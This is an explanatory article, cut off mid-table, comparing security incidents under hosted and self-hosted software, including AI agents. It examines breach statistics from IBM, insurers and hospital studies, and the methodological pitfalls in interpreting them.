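# Does centralized hosting reduce security incidents compared with self-hosting?

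## What counts as hosted, self-hosted and a security incident?

Software is hosted when one organisation, the host, runs it for others, who use it over the internet. It is self-hosted when the organisation that uses it also runs and maintains it. Email, payroll and file storage are available both ways, and so now are AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model takes actions through tools, accounts or a computer. Hosts argue that hosting is safer, and they may be right, but moving to a host can change an organisation's security record in several ways that people often confuse. It can reduce the number of incidents, leave the number unchanged but make the host responsible for preventing some of them, or replace many small failures, each at one organisation, with a rare large one that affects thousands at once.

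A clinic with a dozen staff, for example, needs email and would like an assistant agent that reads incoming messages and books appointments. For each, it has more than two options for who runs the software.

### From the cupboard to the subscription

The oldest option is on-premises hosting, where the clinic keeps the machine in its own building. The clinic installs the mail software, applies fixes and replaces the disk when it fails. In Microsoft's current guidance for cloud customers, an organisation in this position owns "the whole stack".

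The clinic could instead rent a server from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The provider looks after the building, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine into many rented ones, and the clinic looks after the rest. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, a customer with a rented server must patch the operating system, maintain any software it installs and configure the firewall. AWS's documentation for these servers also makes the customer responsible for the credentials staff use to connect and the permissions attached to the machine. A mail server on a rented machine is therefore as self-hosted as the one in the cupboard, because the clinic still has to install fixes for flaws in the mail software.

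On a managed platform, the provider also runs the operating system and often a database or storage system, while the customer supplies an application or just data. AWS runs its S3 storage and DynamoDB database services this way. If the clinic had its own booking program, it could store the bookings in DynamoDB. The clinic would then have to fix flaws in the program, while AWS would fix flaws in the database.

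The clinic could instead subscribe to a webmail service and never see a server. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US government's standards institute, uses web-based email as its example of this arrangement, in which the customer controls at most a few settings.

Mell and Grance named the three cloud arrangements infrastructure as a service (the rented server), platform as a service and software as a service, and AWS and Microsoft still use these names. All three are "in the cloud", so that phrase is nearly useless for identifying who runs the software. "Private cloud" is also ambiguous, because Mell and Grance define it as infrastructure for the exclusive use of one organisation, on or off its premises, operated by the organisation or an outside company. A claim that "the cloud" is safer than on-premises systems could therefore be about finished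 hosted services or about self-hosted servers in somebody else's building.

The duties fall out roughly as follows.

| Duty | On-premises machine | Rented server | Managed platform | Finished hosted software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Customer | Host | Host | Host |
| Patches | Customer | Customer, for the operating system and everything on it | Host for the platform, customer for its own application | Host |
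| Settings | Customer | Customer, including the firewall | Host for the platform, customer for its application and data | Host, apart from a few that the customer can change |
| Accounts and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Monitoring | Customer | Host for the hardware, customer for the rest | Host for the platform, customer for its application and users | Host for the service, customer for its own users |
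| Data | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The monitoring row is an inference from the others and assumes that each party monitors what it runs. The rows for accounts and data are better supported, because Microsoft lists four things that remain the customer's responsibility in every arrangement: data, endpoints (the laptops and phones that staff use), accounts and access management.

Providers call this division shared responsibility. AWS describes its own job as security "of" the cloud and the customer's as security "in" the cloud. Each party mostly looks after its own part rather than checking the other's. AWS patches its infrastructure and trains its employees, while the customer patches its own operating system and applications and trains its own employees. Customers often don't notice which tasks are theirs.

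### Breaches, open doors and outages

Security statistics depend heavily on what their compilers count. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly compilation of cases from almost a hundred contributors, defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. It defines a breach as an incident that results in the confirmed, not just potential, disclosure of data to an unauthorized party. In everyday usage, the term is slightly broader and covers any incident in which someone gains access to data or systems without permission, whether or not anyone can prove that data left.

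Suppose the clinic's receptionist sets a folder of scanned referral letters to "anyone with the link". This is a misconfiguration, because a setting, rather than a flaw in the software, has left the letters open. They can stay exposed for years without any known harm. If a stranger finds the link and downloads them, the clinic has had a breach. Whether the folder counts as exposed or breached may depend on luck, or on whether the clinic kept logs that would show the download. Researchers who scan the internet for open systems count exposures, while insurers who pay claims count something much closer to harm.

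An outage is a period in which people cannot use a service, whatever the cause. If a flood of junk traffic knocks out the clinic's mail for a day, that is an outage caused by an attack. Verizon counts such attacks as incidents but usually not as breaches, since the attackers rarely take data. A failed disk or a bad update can stop the mail for just as long without an attacker. Verizon's classification scheme includes error and environmental causes alongside hacking and malware, so an incident in its sense does not require an attacker. Other compilers of incident data record only attacks.

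Whether a report counts incidents or confirmed breaches can reverse a ranking. Verizon's 2026 report lists 3,809 incidents in finance and insurance and 1,492 in healthcare, so finance looks about two and a half times worse. But healthcare looks slightly worse by confirmed breaches, with 1,438 against 1,300 in finance. That is nearly all of the healthcare incidents but only about a third of the finance ones. Attackers are unlikely to be three times as successful against hospitals as against banks, and Verizon warns that reporting rules differ between industries and affect how each one appears. These figures are also counts rather than rates, since they aren't divided by the number of banks or clinics.

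### How often, and how bad

Hosting can change the frequency and severity of security incidents in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, 100 clinics with 2,000 patients each run their own servers, and each clinic has a 5% chance per year of a breach that exposes all of its patients' records. On average, five clinics are breached each year, exposing the records of 10,000 patients.

Now suppose all hundred clinics move to one host, which also has a 5% chance of a breach in any year, and a breach there reaches every clinic. Breaches fall from an average of five a year to one every twenty years, a drop of 99%. But each clinic still has a 5% chance of losing its records each year, and the average number of exposed patients is still 10,000 a year. A count of incidents would therefore show a large improvement, even though the average number of affected clinics hasn't changed. The worst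 year is also far worse, because a single breach now exposes 200,000 patients, whereas exposing even 30,000 in one year used to be very unlikely.

The example is unfair to hosts in two ways. A professional host probably does have a lower chance of a breach than a clinic with no IT staff, and if its chance were 1%, the average harm would fall by four fifths. Hosts also try to isolate customers who share machines and code (a multi-tenant design), so that one failure need not reach everyone. The number of people or organisations a failure reaches is its blast radius. We need evidence to establish a host's actual breach probability and blast radius, and the example shows only that we shouldn't infer one from the other.

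### The parts of an agent

The question "who hosts it?" has several answers for an AI agent because an agent has several parts. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text or instructions. An ordinary program gives the model the user's request and whatever the agent has read, then carries out the model's instructions. The program uses tools, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser, and needs credentials (passwords and keys) to access them.

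Different organisations can host each of these. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to AI models, describes OpenClaw as a self-hosted assistant that connects chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram to model providers. In LiteLLM's set-up, a message goes from the chat app to OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines, then to LiteLLM's routing software, and then to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The user has to supply at least one API key, a secret string that gives access to the provider's service. If the clinic built its booking agent this way, it would run OpenClaw and the routing software itself. Other companies would run the chat app and the model, and the text of patients' messages would pass through both.

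The clinic could run the model on its own machines too. *Liberate your OpenClaw*, from Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, recommends hosted models to people who want a capable agent quickly. For people who want privacy, full local control and no bill, it recommends llama.cpp, a program that runs a model on the user's own machine. OpenClaw's settings support both hosted services, such as Anthropic's and Google's, and programs that serve a model from a nearby computer.

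In practice, a deployment can mix hosted and self-hosted parts. OpenClaw's guide to local models advises users who run a local model to keep hosted models configured as fallbacks. One of its sample configurations puts an Anthropic model first, a local model second and another Anthropic model third. A clinic that copied it would host its own agent but normally send the agent's messages to Anthropic, processing them on its own hardware only when the first model failed.

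The hosted agent platform is at the other end of the range. The provider runs customers' agents and holds or brokers their credentials, so the clinic would hand over access to its mailbox as well as the text in it. The clinic would still keep some duties. For its AI services, Microsoft takes on the infrastructure, model hosting and platform-level safeguards. Customers must protect sensitive data and deal with prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in something the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. A patient's email could contain such text no matter who owned the server.

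The customer's other responsibilities vary, much as they do with ordinary software. In Microsoft's breakdown, an organisation that builds its own models on rented Azure machines secures the models, the data and the applications. With Copilot, Microsoft's finished assistant, it manages how staff use the service and secures the data they give it or get from it. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, has since published a framework with five layers of duties, described separately for AI software, AI platforms and rented infrastructure. So a reader can usually infer from the label "self-hosted agent" where the program runs, but little about where the model runs or who can see the data.

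### The expectation that hosting means fewer incidents

The case for hosting is mainly about resources. Microsoft argues that organisations with their own data centres probably lack the money and staff to carry out all their security duties, and that attackers exploit the gaps. A provider can take over the daily security work. Jay Heiser, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly argued that a large provider can afford experienced specialists and round-the-clock monitoring, and has a strong commercial motive to put security first.

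Gartner's *Cloud Strategy Leadership* (2017), an e-book for managers, forecast that through 2020 workloads on rented public-cloud infrastructure would have at least 60% fewer security incidents than workloads in traditional data centres. It gave no data or method for this figure. Gartner argued that the big providers' security was already at least as good as most companies', and that cloud infrastructure lets customers automate their set-up and so remove human error, which it blamed for most successful attacks.

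The forecast covers only infrastructure as a service, the second column of the table above, where customers still patch and configure their own servers. Had it come true, it would have been evidence for moving the clinic's mail server from the cupboard to a rented machine, but only indirect evidence for switching to webmail. The gain was also expected to come partly from customers doing their own automation well, yet the same e-book predicted that customers would be at fault in 95% of cloud security failures.

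Neither Gartner nor anyone else appears to have checked the 60% forecast. *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019) sets out the firm's newer predictions on cloud security and leaves the figure out. One of the newer predictions was that most enterprises would struggle through 2024 to measure their cloud security risks properly, which would have left few of them able to test the older forecast. Gartner's expectation that the cloud is more secure survived, and it may well be right. But when a Gartner analyst voiced it in TechRepublic's *By 2028, 70% of Workloads Will Run in a Cloud Computing Environment*, it was as a claim about opinion, that "most people would accept" that most cloud deployments are more secure than a traditional data centre.

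The closest thing to a test came from Alert Logic, a company that sells security monitoring. AWSInsider's *'Pure' Public Clouds Found More Secure than Hybrid, Private* (2017) reported that Alert Logic analysed nearly 4,000 of its customers over the 18 months from August 2015 to January 2017. Customers that used only the public cloud averaged 405 incidents each, 34% fewer than the average of 612 for those with on-premises systems. A 60% reduction would have meant about 245. Customers on hosted private clouds averaged 684, and those that mixed public cloud with other systems averaged 977.

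These figures mostly predate the period Gartner had in mind, and they count confirmed threats that warranted further investigation, not breaches. According to BetaNews' *On-premises workloads have more security incidents than those in the public cloud*, Alert Logic's intrusion detection systems had captured these incidents. The averages are per customer, so a company with a large data centre may have recorded more incidents because it had more machines to attack. Still, the direction agrees with Gartner's, and Alert Logic's co-founder Misha Govshteyn said the company had seen the same pattern for years before publishing. He added that lower incident rates need not mean lower risk, especially as businesses were moving their most valuable assets to the public cloud.

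## Why is a fair comparison hard to make?

Alert Logic knew how many customers it had, so it could calculate incidents per customer. Most figures quoted about hosting and security lack such a count. The best-known come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a breach. The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and put the average cost at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026).

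Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 30% of these breaches involved on-premises data, more than any other location. Those breaches also cost the least, an average of $4.56 million, compared with $5.38 million in the public cloud and $5.39 million for data spread over several kinds of location. Security Management, a trade magazine, gives the overall average as $6 million, but that is IBM's figure for AI-enabled breaches alone. Its location figures do fit the pattern of the previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), in which 28% of breaches involved on-premises data and cost an average of $4.01 million.

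Attackers may get into on-premises systems most often, but IBM's data can't establish that. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that on-premises systems "experienced more breaches" than cloud or hybrid ones. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) noted that the on-premises share of breaches had risen from 20% to 30% in two years, and said this suggested that legacy infrastructure "remains a significant vulnerability".

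### The missing denominator

IBM's study included only organisations that had already had a breach. It shows how breaches were divided between data locations, but not how many organisations kept data in each location without a breach. It therefore can't show which location carries a higher risk of a breach.

Write *s* for the on-premises share of breaches and *p* for the on-premises share of all data. The breach rate for on-premises data, relative to data kept elsewhere, is then

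relative rate = (s / p) ÷ ((1 − s) / (1 − p))

IBM reports that 30% of breaches involve on-premises data (*s*), but we have to guess what share of all data is on-premises (*p*). If *p* is 50%, the relative breach rate is 30/70, or about 0.43, so on-premises data is less than half as risky as other data. If *p* is 30%, the rate is 1 and the risks are equal. If *p* is 15%, the rate is (30/15) ÷ (70/85), or about 2.4, so on-premises data is more than twice as risky. These guesses change the relative rate by a factor of more than five, while the cost of on-premises and public-cloud breaches differs by only 15%.

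A survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, offers a possible value for *p*. Techstrong IT (2026) reports that 46% of organisations' workloads in the survey ran in third-party facilities, 44% in their own data centres and 10% in server rooms or cabinets. Counting the last two as on-premises gives 54% and a relative rate of 0.37, which appears to favour self-hosting. But workloads don't measure the quantity of data, and Uptime Institute (2026) counted by facility rather than by capacity. Its third-party group also includes colocation, where customers run their own machines in someone else's building.

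A bigger problem is that many organisations mix types of hosting. Flexera (2026) found that 73% of the organisations it surveyed combine public and private clouds. In IBM's 2025 edition, 28% of breaches involved data held solely on-premises and 30% involved data spread over several kinds of location. IBM doesn't report how many of that 30% began on-premises. Using Uptime's 54% for *p*, the breach rate on-premises relative to elsewhere is 0.33 if none did, 0.64 if half did and 1.18 if all did. So even with an exact value of *p*, on-premises hosting could have anything from a third of the risk to slightly more risk.

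Baker Donelson's point about the trend is harder to dismiss. If on-premises systems hold a shrinking share of workloads but account for a growing share of breaches, their breach rate relative to other systems must be rising, whatever its level. But IBM draws a different sample of organisations each year. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the on-premises share rose by eight percentage points while the share for mixed locations fell by ten, which could reflect a change in the sample or in how people described their systems. The further rise from 28% to 30% amounts to about a dozen organisations.

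IBM's split by location also doesn't match the split between hosted and self-hosted, since its public-cloud group includes rented servers.

Claims about AI have the same gap. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) mentions "similar security incident rates" for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors, and infers that building or buying is not the core problem. But these figures are shares of incidents among organisations that had breaches, not rates. In the 2025 edition, vendors' AI accounted for 29% of AI incidents when delivered as hosted software and 19% when run on the customer's premises. If three times as many organisations used the hosted kind, the on-premises kind would have about twice the incident rate.

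### The largest breaches are left out

IBM excludes very small and very large breaches from its averages, and the breaches in its 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records. The exclusion is sensible for estimating a typical cost, since one enormous breach could outweigh the other 601, and IBM warns against using its cost per record for breaches of millions of records. But it is a serious defect for comparing hosts with self-hosters, because a host's worst breaches are likely to be above the upper limit.

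In the earlier example of a hundred clinics with 2,000 patients each, a breach at one clinic is too small for IBM's sample, and a breach of all 200,000 records at their shared host is too big. If each clinic had 3,000 patients, every self-hosted breach would qualify, but a breach of all 300,000 records at the host still wouldn't. The sample would then include the breaches that centralized hosting is supposed to prevent but omit the large breach that it makes possible. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) had a separate section on "mega breaches", but the 2025 edition has none.

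A failure at a host can still enter the sample through the host's customers. IBM's study treats each organisation as a separate case, so Ponemon could interview every clinic affected by the same failure. Compromises of vendors and other suppliers accounted for 15% of breaches in the 2025 edition. But the study collected no information identifying the organisations, so its data can't show whether ten such breaches came from ten suppliers or from one.

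A breach at a host can reasonably be counted as one event, a thousand affected customers or several million exposed people. A clinic choosing a supplier should care about the chance that its own records get out, which means counting affected customers. A health ministry should also care about how many clinics could fail on the same day, which means counting events and their sizes.

The timing of a study matters too. Suppose, as before, that the shared host has a 5% chance of a breach each year. A three-year study would find about fifteen breaches among the self-hosted clinics, but it would have an 86% chance of finding none among the hosted ones. If the study included a year when the host was breached, hosting would look several times worse than self-hosting. The underlying risk to each clinic is the same in both cases.

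### Who moves, and who finds out

Organisations that move to a host differ from those that keep hosting their own systems. Dubie (2026), writing about the Uptime survey, notes that security and regulatory requirements keep many workloads on-premises. IBM's report describes on-premises storage as "where organizations tend to keep their most valuable assets". If so, on-premises systems attract more determined attackers and would have more breaches even if their owners ran them as well as a host would. In 2017, however, Alert Logic's co-founder said that businesses were moving their most valuable assets to the public cloud. The direction of this bias may have changed since then, or it may depend on the industry.

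Differences in money and staff probably bias the comparison towards centralized hosting. An organisation that can plan and pay for a migration is likely to be better run than one that can't. Migrating also makes people list their old systems and switch some of them off, and this cleanup would account for part of any later fall in the breach rate.

Average costs can also differ because the groups contain different organisations. Breaches in the United States averaged $11.5 million in IBM's 2026 edition. American organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample, and if their share was similar in 2026, their breaches cost about $7 million more than everybody else's. An American share about 11 percentage points higher in the public-cloud group would then produce the whole $0.82 million gap between public-cloud and on-premises breaches, even if where the data was hosted had no effect. IBM hasn't published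 a comparison that adjusts for country.

Differences in detection also distort the comparison, because unnoticed breaches aren't counted. In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, organisations' own security teams and tools found only half of the breaches. Well-meaning outsiders found 31%, and attackers disclosed the other 19%. Suppose self-hosting clinics have ten breaches and notice four, while the same number of hosted clinics have six and learn of five because the host monitors their systems. The hosted clinics would have more recorded breaches, even though hosting had prevented four in ten.

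IBM's figures on how long breaches last have the same weakness. In the 2025 edition, organisations took an average of 217 days to find and contain an on-premises breach and 251 days for one in the public cloud. On-premises breaches may be easier to spot. Or small organisations with no logs to search may never find the harder ones, which would then be missing from the average.

Hosts say they can most help organisations like a clinic with a dozen staff and no security programme, but IBM's report provides little evidence about them because Ponemon's sample is unlikely to include many. IBM believes that the sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that the researchers chose the sample by judgement, so margins of error don't apply, and that they never tested whether organisations that declined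 to take part were different. It also notes that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the report's findings favour.

### What a good test would look like

A fair test compares organisations that differ only in who runs their software, counts breaches the same way for both groups, and records how many organisations had none. The kinds of evidence below are ordered from closest to this ideal to furthest from it.

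| Kind of evidence | What it deals with | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, such as a lottery that decides which organisations move this year | Differences between those that move and those that stay | Uneven detection, and too few hosts to observe a rare large failure |
| The same organisation before and after a move, alongside others that haven't moved yet | Lasting differences, such as industry | Anything else that changed at the time of the move |
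| The same software, hosted and self-hosted, over the same period | Differences between products | Customers choose their version |
| Breach rates across many organisations, adjusted for size and industry | The missing denominator | Differences that nobody measured, such as the skill of the staff |
| Unadjusted rates, such as Alert Logic's | Part of the denominator | Size, industry and almost everything else |
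| Shares among organisations with a breach, such as IBM's | What a breach costs once it has happened | No denominator |
| Forecasts, such as Gartner's 60% | Nothing | The forecaster's assumptions |

Insurers can calculate the adjusted rates in the fourth row because they know how many companies they cover and how many file claims. Researchers can do the same for hospitals when they have a full list of them.

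The order of the second and third rows is debatable. Comparing two versions of the same software is the better test of whether hosts install fixes faster, since a researcher can sometimes scan both from outside with the same tool. But it misses breaches unrelated to the software, such as those caused by a stolen password. Following an organisation through a move captures those too, so it comes closer to answering the clinic's question.

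Before-and-after studies can mislead because organisations often make changes just after something has gone wrong. Suppose self-hosting clinics have a 5% chance of a breach each year, and a study looks only at those that moved to a host after having one. All of them had a breach in the year before the move, but only about 5% would have had another in the year after it, even if they had stayed where they were. Hosting would seem to have prevented 95% of breaches even if it had no effect. Many clinics would also have spent more on security at the same time, as 64% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study planned to do after their breach. A fair study therefore needs a comparison group that also had breaches but hasn't yet moved.

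Random assignment avoids this, but it would need a lot of clinics. If centralized hosting halved the annual chance of a breach from 5% to 2.5%, a one-year trial would need about 900 clinics in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. A health service that is already moving all its clinics, but can't move them all at once, could run a trial at lower cost by choosing the order at random.

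Even a trial of that size would reveal little about the largest failures. If all 900 hosted clinics used one provider, the trial would include only one host. If that host had a 1% chance each year of a breach that reached every customer, the researchers would have a 95% chance of seeing none in five years. They would need to watch a hundred such hosts to expect one a year. Evidence about failures of that kind has to come from the histories of hosts that have already had them.

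## Do organisations that use hosted services have fewer breaches?

Researchers have followed American hospitals as they adopted cloud services, and insurers have compared claims from companies that run their own email or remote-access equipment with claims from companies that don't. Unlike IBM's sample, both sources include organisations that had no breach. Together they suggest that organisations on hosted services have somewhat fewer breaches, at least once they have had a few years to adjust. But the advantage is probably smaller than the insurers' headline ratios imply, and for email, which host an organisation chooses seems to matter at least as much as whether it self-hosts.

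### Hospitals that moved their storage

*Dark Clouds on the Horizon?* (Li, Kettinger and Yoo, 2024) examines how breaches changed over time at American hospitals that kept data in cloud storage from vendors such as AWS, Microsoft and Box. It identifies these hospitals using a database of hospital IT systems compiled by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), a trade association. It distinguishes external breaches, in which an outsider gets in, from internal ones, in which an employee steals data or exposes it by accident.

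Li and colleagues found that hospitals with cloud storage had more external breaches and more accidental internal breaches in the short term. Over time, the link with external breaches weakened until it was no longer statistically significant, and accidental internal breaches became less common than they would have been without cloud storage. Cloud storage had no significant link with malicious internal breaches.

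Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to managers being busy at first with making the new storage work and turning to its security later. Interviews with heads of IT and security supported this account, though Li and colleagues treat the interviews only as anecdotes. The pattern could also arise because hospitals keep their old storage running during the move, which gives attackers two targets, or because the new storage has better logs, so staff notice breaches they would once have missed.

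Hosting may not explain all of the early increase, because hospitals that adopt cloud storage may be digitising more of their records at the same time. *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, which also uses the HIMSS database, found that adopting electronic health records was associated with a 3.081 times higher risk of a breach. Accidental breaches made up most of the increase, and the risk rose more in larger hospitals. A hospital that replaced its paper files and rented cloud storage in the same year would probably have had more accidents even if it had run the storage itself.

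### Separating the host's effect from the hospital's

Hospitals choose whether to move to cloud storage, so Li and colleagues had to separate its effect from that of other differences between hospitals that moved and those that didn't. They began by estimating each hospital's likelihood of adopting cloud storage from its recorded characteristics, then matched hospitals that had moved with hospitals that hadn't but had about the same estimated likelihood. If two hospitals each had an estimated 40% chance of adopting and only one did, the other shows roughly what would have happened without the move.

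They tried including the number of breaches in the previous three years among these characteristics, but dropped it because it didn't significantly predict adoption. That is mildly reassuring, because it suggests hospitals weren't mostly moving after a bad year, as the clinics in the earlier example did. But breaches are rare, so the researchers could have missed a modest link.

Matching can't adjust for characteristics that nobody recorded, such as how capable the head of IT is. To account for these, Li and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that makes hospitals more likely to use cloud storage but affects their breaches in no other way. Their instrument was the use of cloud storage by other hospitals in the same local area. A hospital may well copy its neighbours, but their choice of storage shouldn't otherwise affect whether its own records leak.

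In its simplest form, the method compares areas where cloud storage is common with areas where it is rare:

effect of adoption = difference in breach rates ÷ difference in adoption rates

With invented numbers, the first group of areas might have 60% of hospitals using cloud storage and an annual breach rate of 9%, compared with 40% and 10% in the second group. Adoption is then 20 percentage points higher in the first group and the breach rate is one point lower, so the estimated effect of adoption is a five-point fall in the breach rate (−1 ÷ 0.2).

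The division also magnifies mistakes. If hospitals in cloud-heavy areas had a breach rate one point lower because they shared a good regional security team, researchers would wrongly attribute a five-point reduction to cloud storage. They can argue that an instrument is related to breaches only through cloud storage, but they can't fully test this.

Menon, Jung and Ngac (2024), in *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare*, studied cloud applications rather than storage. They combined HIMSS data for 2011 to 2017 with public breach reports collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, and found that hospitals that adopted cloud applications were less likely to have a breach. They describe the findings as preliminary.

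Their method was a control function, which has two steps. The researchers first predict which hospitals will adopt, usually with the help of an instrument like the one above. The part of each hospital's decision that the prediction misses, *v*, reflects things that nobody recorded. They then include *v* in the model of breaches:

adoption = predicted adoption + *v*

breach risk = β × adoption + ρ × *v* + other factors

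Here β is the effect of adoption, and ρ measures how closely the unexplained part of the adoption decision is associated with breaches. If hospitals with unusually able IT directors adopt more often than predicted and also have fewer breaches, ρ is negative, and the directors' work is no longer counted as an effect of the cloud. This method still needs a good instrument, and in a simple linear model it gives the same estimate as using an instrumental variable directly. Researchers often prefer it when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a hospital has a breach.

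### Why storage and applications can give different answers

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the table of duties above, cloud storage is close to the managed platform, while a cloud application is finished hosted software that leaves the hospital less to do. We therefore expect applications to reduce breaches more than storage does, and new storage to give staff more opportunities for mistakes.

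The time since adoption matters as well. Suppose cloud storage caused two extra breaches per hundred hospitals in each of the first two years and prevented one in every later year. The total would be one extra breach after five years and one fewer after seven, so two studies of the same hospitals could reach opposite conclusions because one ran longer. Li and colleagues estimated the short-term and long-term effects separately, whereas a single estimate for 2011 to 2017 would combine hospitals that had just moved with some that had moved years before.

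The teams also measured breaches differently. Menon and colleagues looked at whether a hospital had any breach, so a fall in accidental breaches could hide a rise in break-ins.

I would give more weight to the pattern that Li and colleagues found, because they followed it over time and by type of breach.

Attackers' methods have also changed since 2017, when the data of Menon and colleagues end. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files until the victim pays, had not yet made a habit of stealing the files as well.

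### More cloud services, more breaches

Simpler comparisons can show more breaches among companies that use more cloud services. CyberCube's *More Cloudy, Less Chance of Data Breach?* covers 5,409 companies worldwide and breaches between July 2015 and June 2020. Companies with no recent breach had an average of 7.1 cloud services installed, compared with 12.3 for those with one breach and 31.6 for those with several. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, warns that this is only a correlation.

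Firm size could explain most of the association between breaches and the number of cloud services a firm uses. In Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report*, the insurer's claims rate for 2024 was 1.07% among businesses with less than $25 million in revenue and 5.97% among those with more than $100 million. Larger companies also buy more software of every kind. Suppose 1,000 small firms each use five cloud services and have a 1% chance of a breach, while 100 large firms each use 40 and have a 6% chance. On average, ten small firms and six large ones would have a breach. Those 16 firms would use an average of 18 cloud services, compared with eight for the rest, even though cloud services have no effect on breaches in this example.

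CyberCube sampled companies by revenue, which should remove part of this effect. But two companies with the same revenue can differ greatly in staff, offices and suppliers. A company may also buy cloud services after a breach to improve its security. The number of cloud services doesn't show whether a company still runs its own servers, so a firm with thirty subscriptions may self-host just as much as a firm with seven.

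### Ransomware and the door to the office network

Some insurers can compare claims between products because they scan policyholders' systems from the internet to see which products they use. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one company insured for one year). Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that the insurer Coalition has more than 100,000 customers in five countries.

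Their most striking figures are about virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff reach an organisation's internal systems from outside. An on-premises VPN usually runs on a device at the edge of the office network that accepts connections from the internet. A clinic that used only webmail and other ready-made hosted software might not need a VPN, because it would have no internal systems to reach.

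According to At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*, companies with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as companies with no detectable VPN. Companies with other on-premises VPNs were 3.7 times as likely. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) describes the comparison group, for on-premises VPNs as a whole, as companies with "a cloud-based VPN or no VPN at all". The figures therefore don't compare on-premises VPNs with hosted VPNs alone.

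The comparison group may also include companies whose VPN the scans missed, which would make on-premises VPNs look safer than they are. If an on-premises VPN carried five times the risk of having no VPN, and a fifth of the comparison group had one that nobody detected, the group's risk would be 1.8 times that of companies without a VPN. The measured ratio would be only 2.8. But attackers may also find it harder to detect a VPN that the insurer's scans miss, so the error is probably smaller.

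Company size, by contrast, pushes the ratio up. In 2024, At-Bay's policyholders with revenues of $25 million to $100 million had ransomware claims 4.6 times as often as those below $25 million, and those above $100 million had them 5.5 times as often. Larger companies are also more likely to have an office network that needs a VPN. If 60% of companies with an on-premises VPN were small, 30% medium-sized and 10% large, against 90%, 8% and 2% of the others, size alone would produce a ratio of about 1.8, leaving a factor of about two for the VPN itself. At-Bay adjusted its first email ranking for size, and if it did the same for VPNs, the 3.7 needs no reduction for size.

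Coalition's figures give another reason to suspect that company size distorts the comparison. In its *2024 Cyber Claims Report*, businesses with an internet-exposed Cisco ASA, a combined firewall and VPN device, had 4.71 times the usual claims frequency in 2023. The ratio was 2.15 for exposed Fortinet devices and 2.51 for exposed remote desktops, which let someone control an office computer from elsewhere. These ratios cover all claims, and 56% of Coalition's claims that year were for hacked mailboxes and fraudulent payments, which a firewall is unlikely to cause. If Cisco users made those claims at the usual rate, they would have to make all other claims at about nine times the usual rate to reach 4.71 overall. It is more likely that companies with these devices are larger and attract more attacks of every kind.

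Size probably doesn't explain all of this, though, because attackers often get in through the devices themselves. At-Bay reports that VPNs were the entry point for 38% of its ransomware claims with a known entry point in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Help Net Security gives a lower figure for Coalition, where VPNs featured in 59% of ransomware cases with a confirmed technology. Like IBM's figures, these are shares rather than rates, but they show that most of these attacks now start with equipment that companies maintain themselves.

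The rise in 2025 came largely from one gang. Akira accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims that year, and 86% of its victims had a device made by SonicWall. At-Bay believes the gang chose its victims by the device, and attributes a 53% surge in ransomware claims in the second half of the year to Akira. Self-hosters who all buy the same device can therefore fail in the same month, contrary to the assumption in the earlier example of the hundred clinics that each self-hosted server fails independently. The attackers still have to break into each network separately.

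Attackers also seem to have changed their methods as email filtering improved. Email was the way in for 6% of ransomware cases in 2024, according to At-Bay's *2025 InsurSec Report* (2025), and for none in 2025. At-Bay attributes the drop to email providers getting better at removing dangerous messages. If gangs responded by attacking VPNs instead, some of the gain from better hosted email came from shifting attacks to companies that still run their own remote access.

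Both insurers sell security monitoring, so they have a reason to stress these dangers. At-Bay reports that none of the customers of its round-the-clock monitoring filed an Akira claim in 2025, and Coalition says that its policyholders have 73% fewer claims than the industry average.

Insurers also turn away some of the riskiest applicants or persuade them to improve. Coalition reports that 614 businesses asked it for a quote in 2024, ignored its warnings, did not buy a policy and later suffered a ransomware attack. Self-hosters with insurance are therefore probably better run than those without it, so the gap between hosted and self-hosted systems may be wider among uninsured organisations.

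### Who runs the mail server

Email allows a cleaner comparison, because almost every company has it and At-Bay's customers are spread across a few products. Microsoft Exchange is mail software that an organisation can run on its own server. Microsoft 365 includes a hosted version, Exchange Online. Google Workspace is available only as a hosted service.

Tyra's *Ranking Email Security Solutions* compared At-Bay's claims for the three products from mid-2018 to May 2022, adjusting for company size, industry and location. At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024) repeated the comparison for 2021 to mid-2024. Both left out companies that had added a separate email security product. The rates are most useful for comparing the products with each other.

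| | Mid-2018 to May 2022 | 2021 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace (hosted) | 0.070% | 0.053% |
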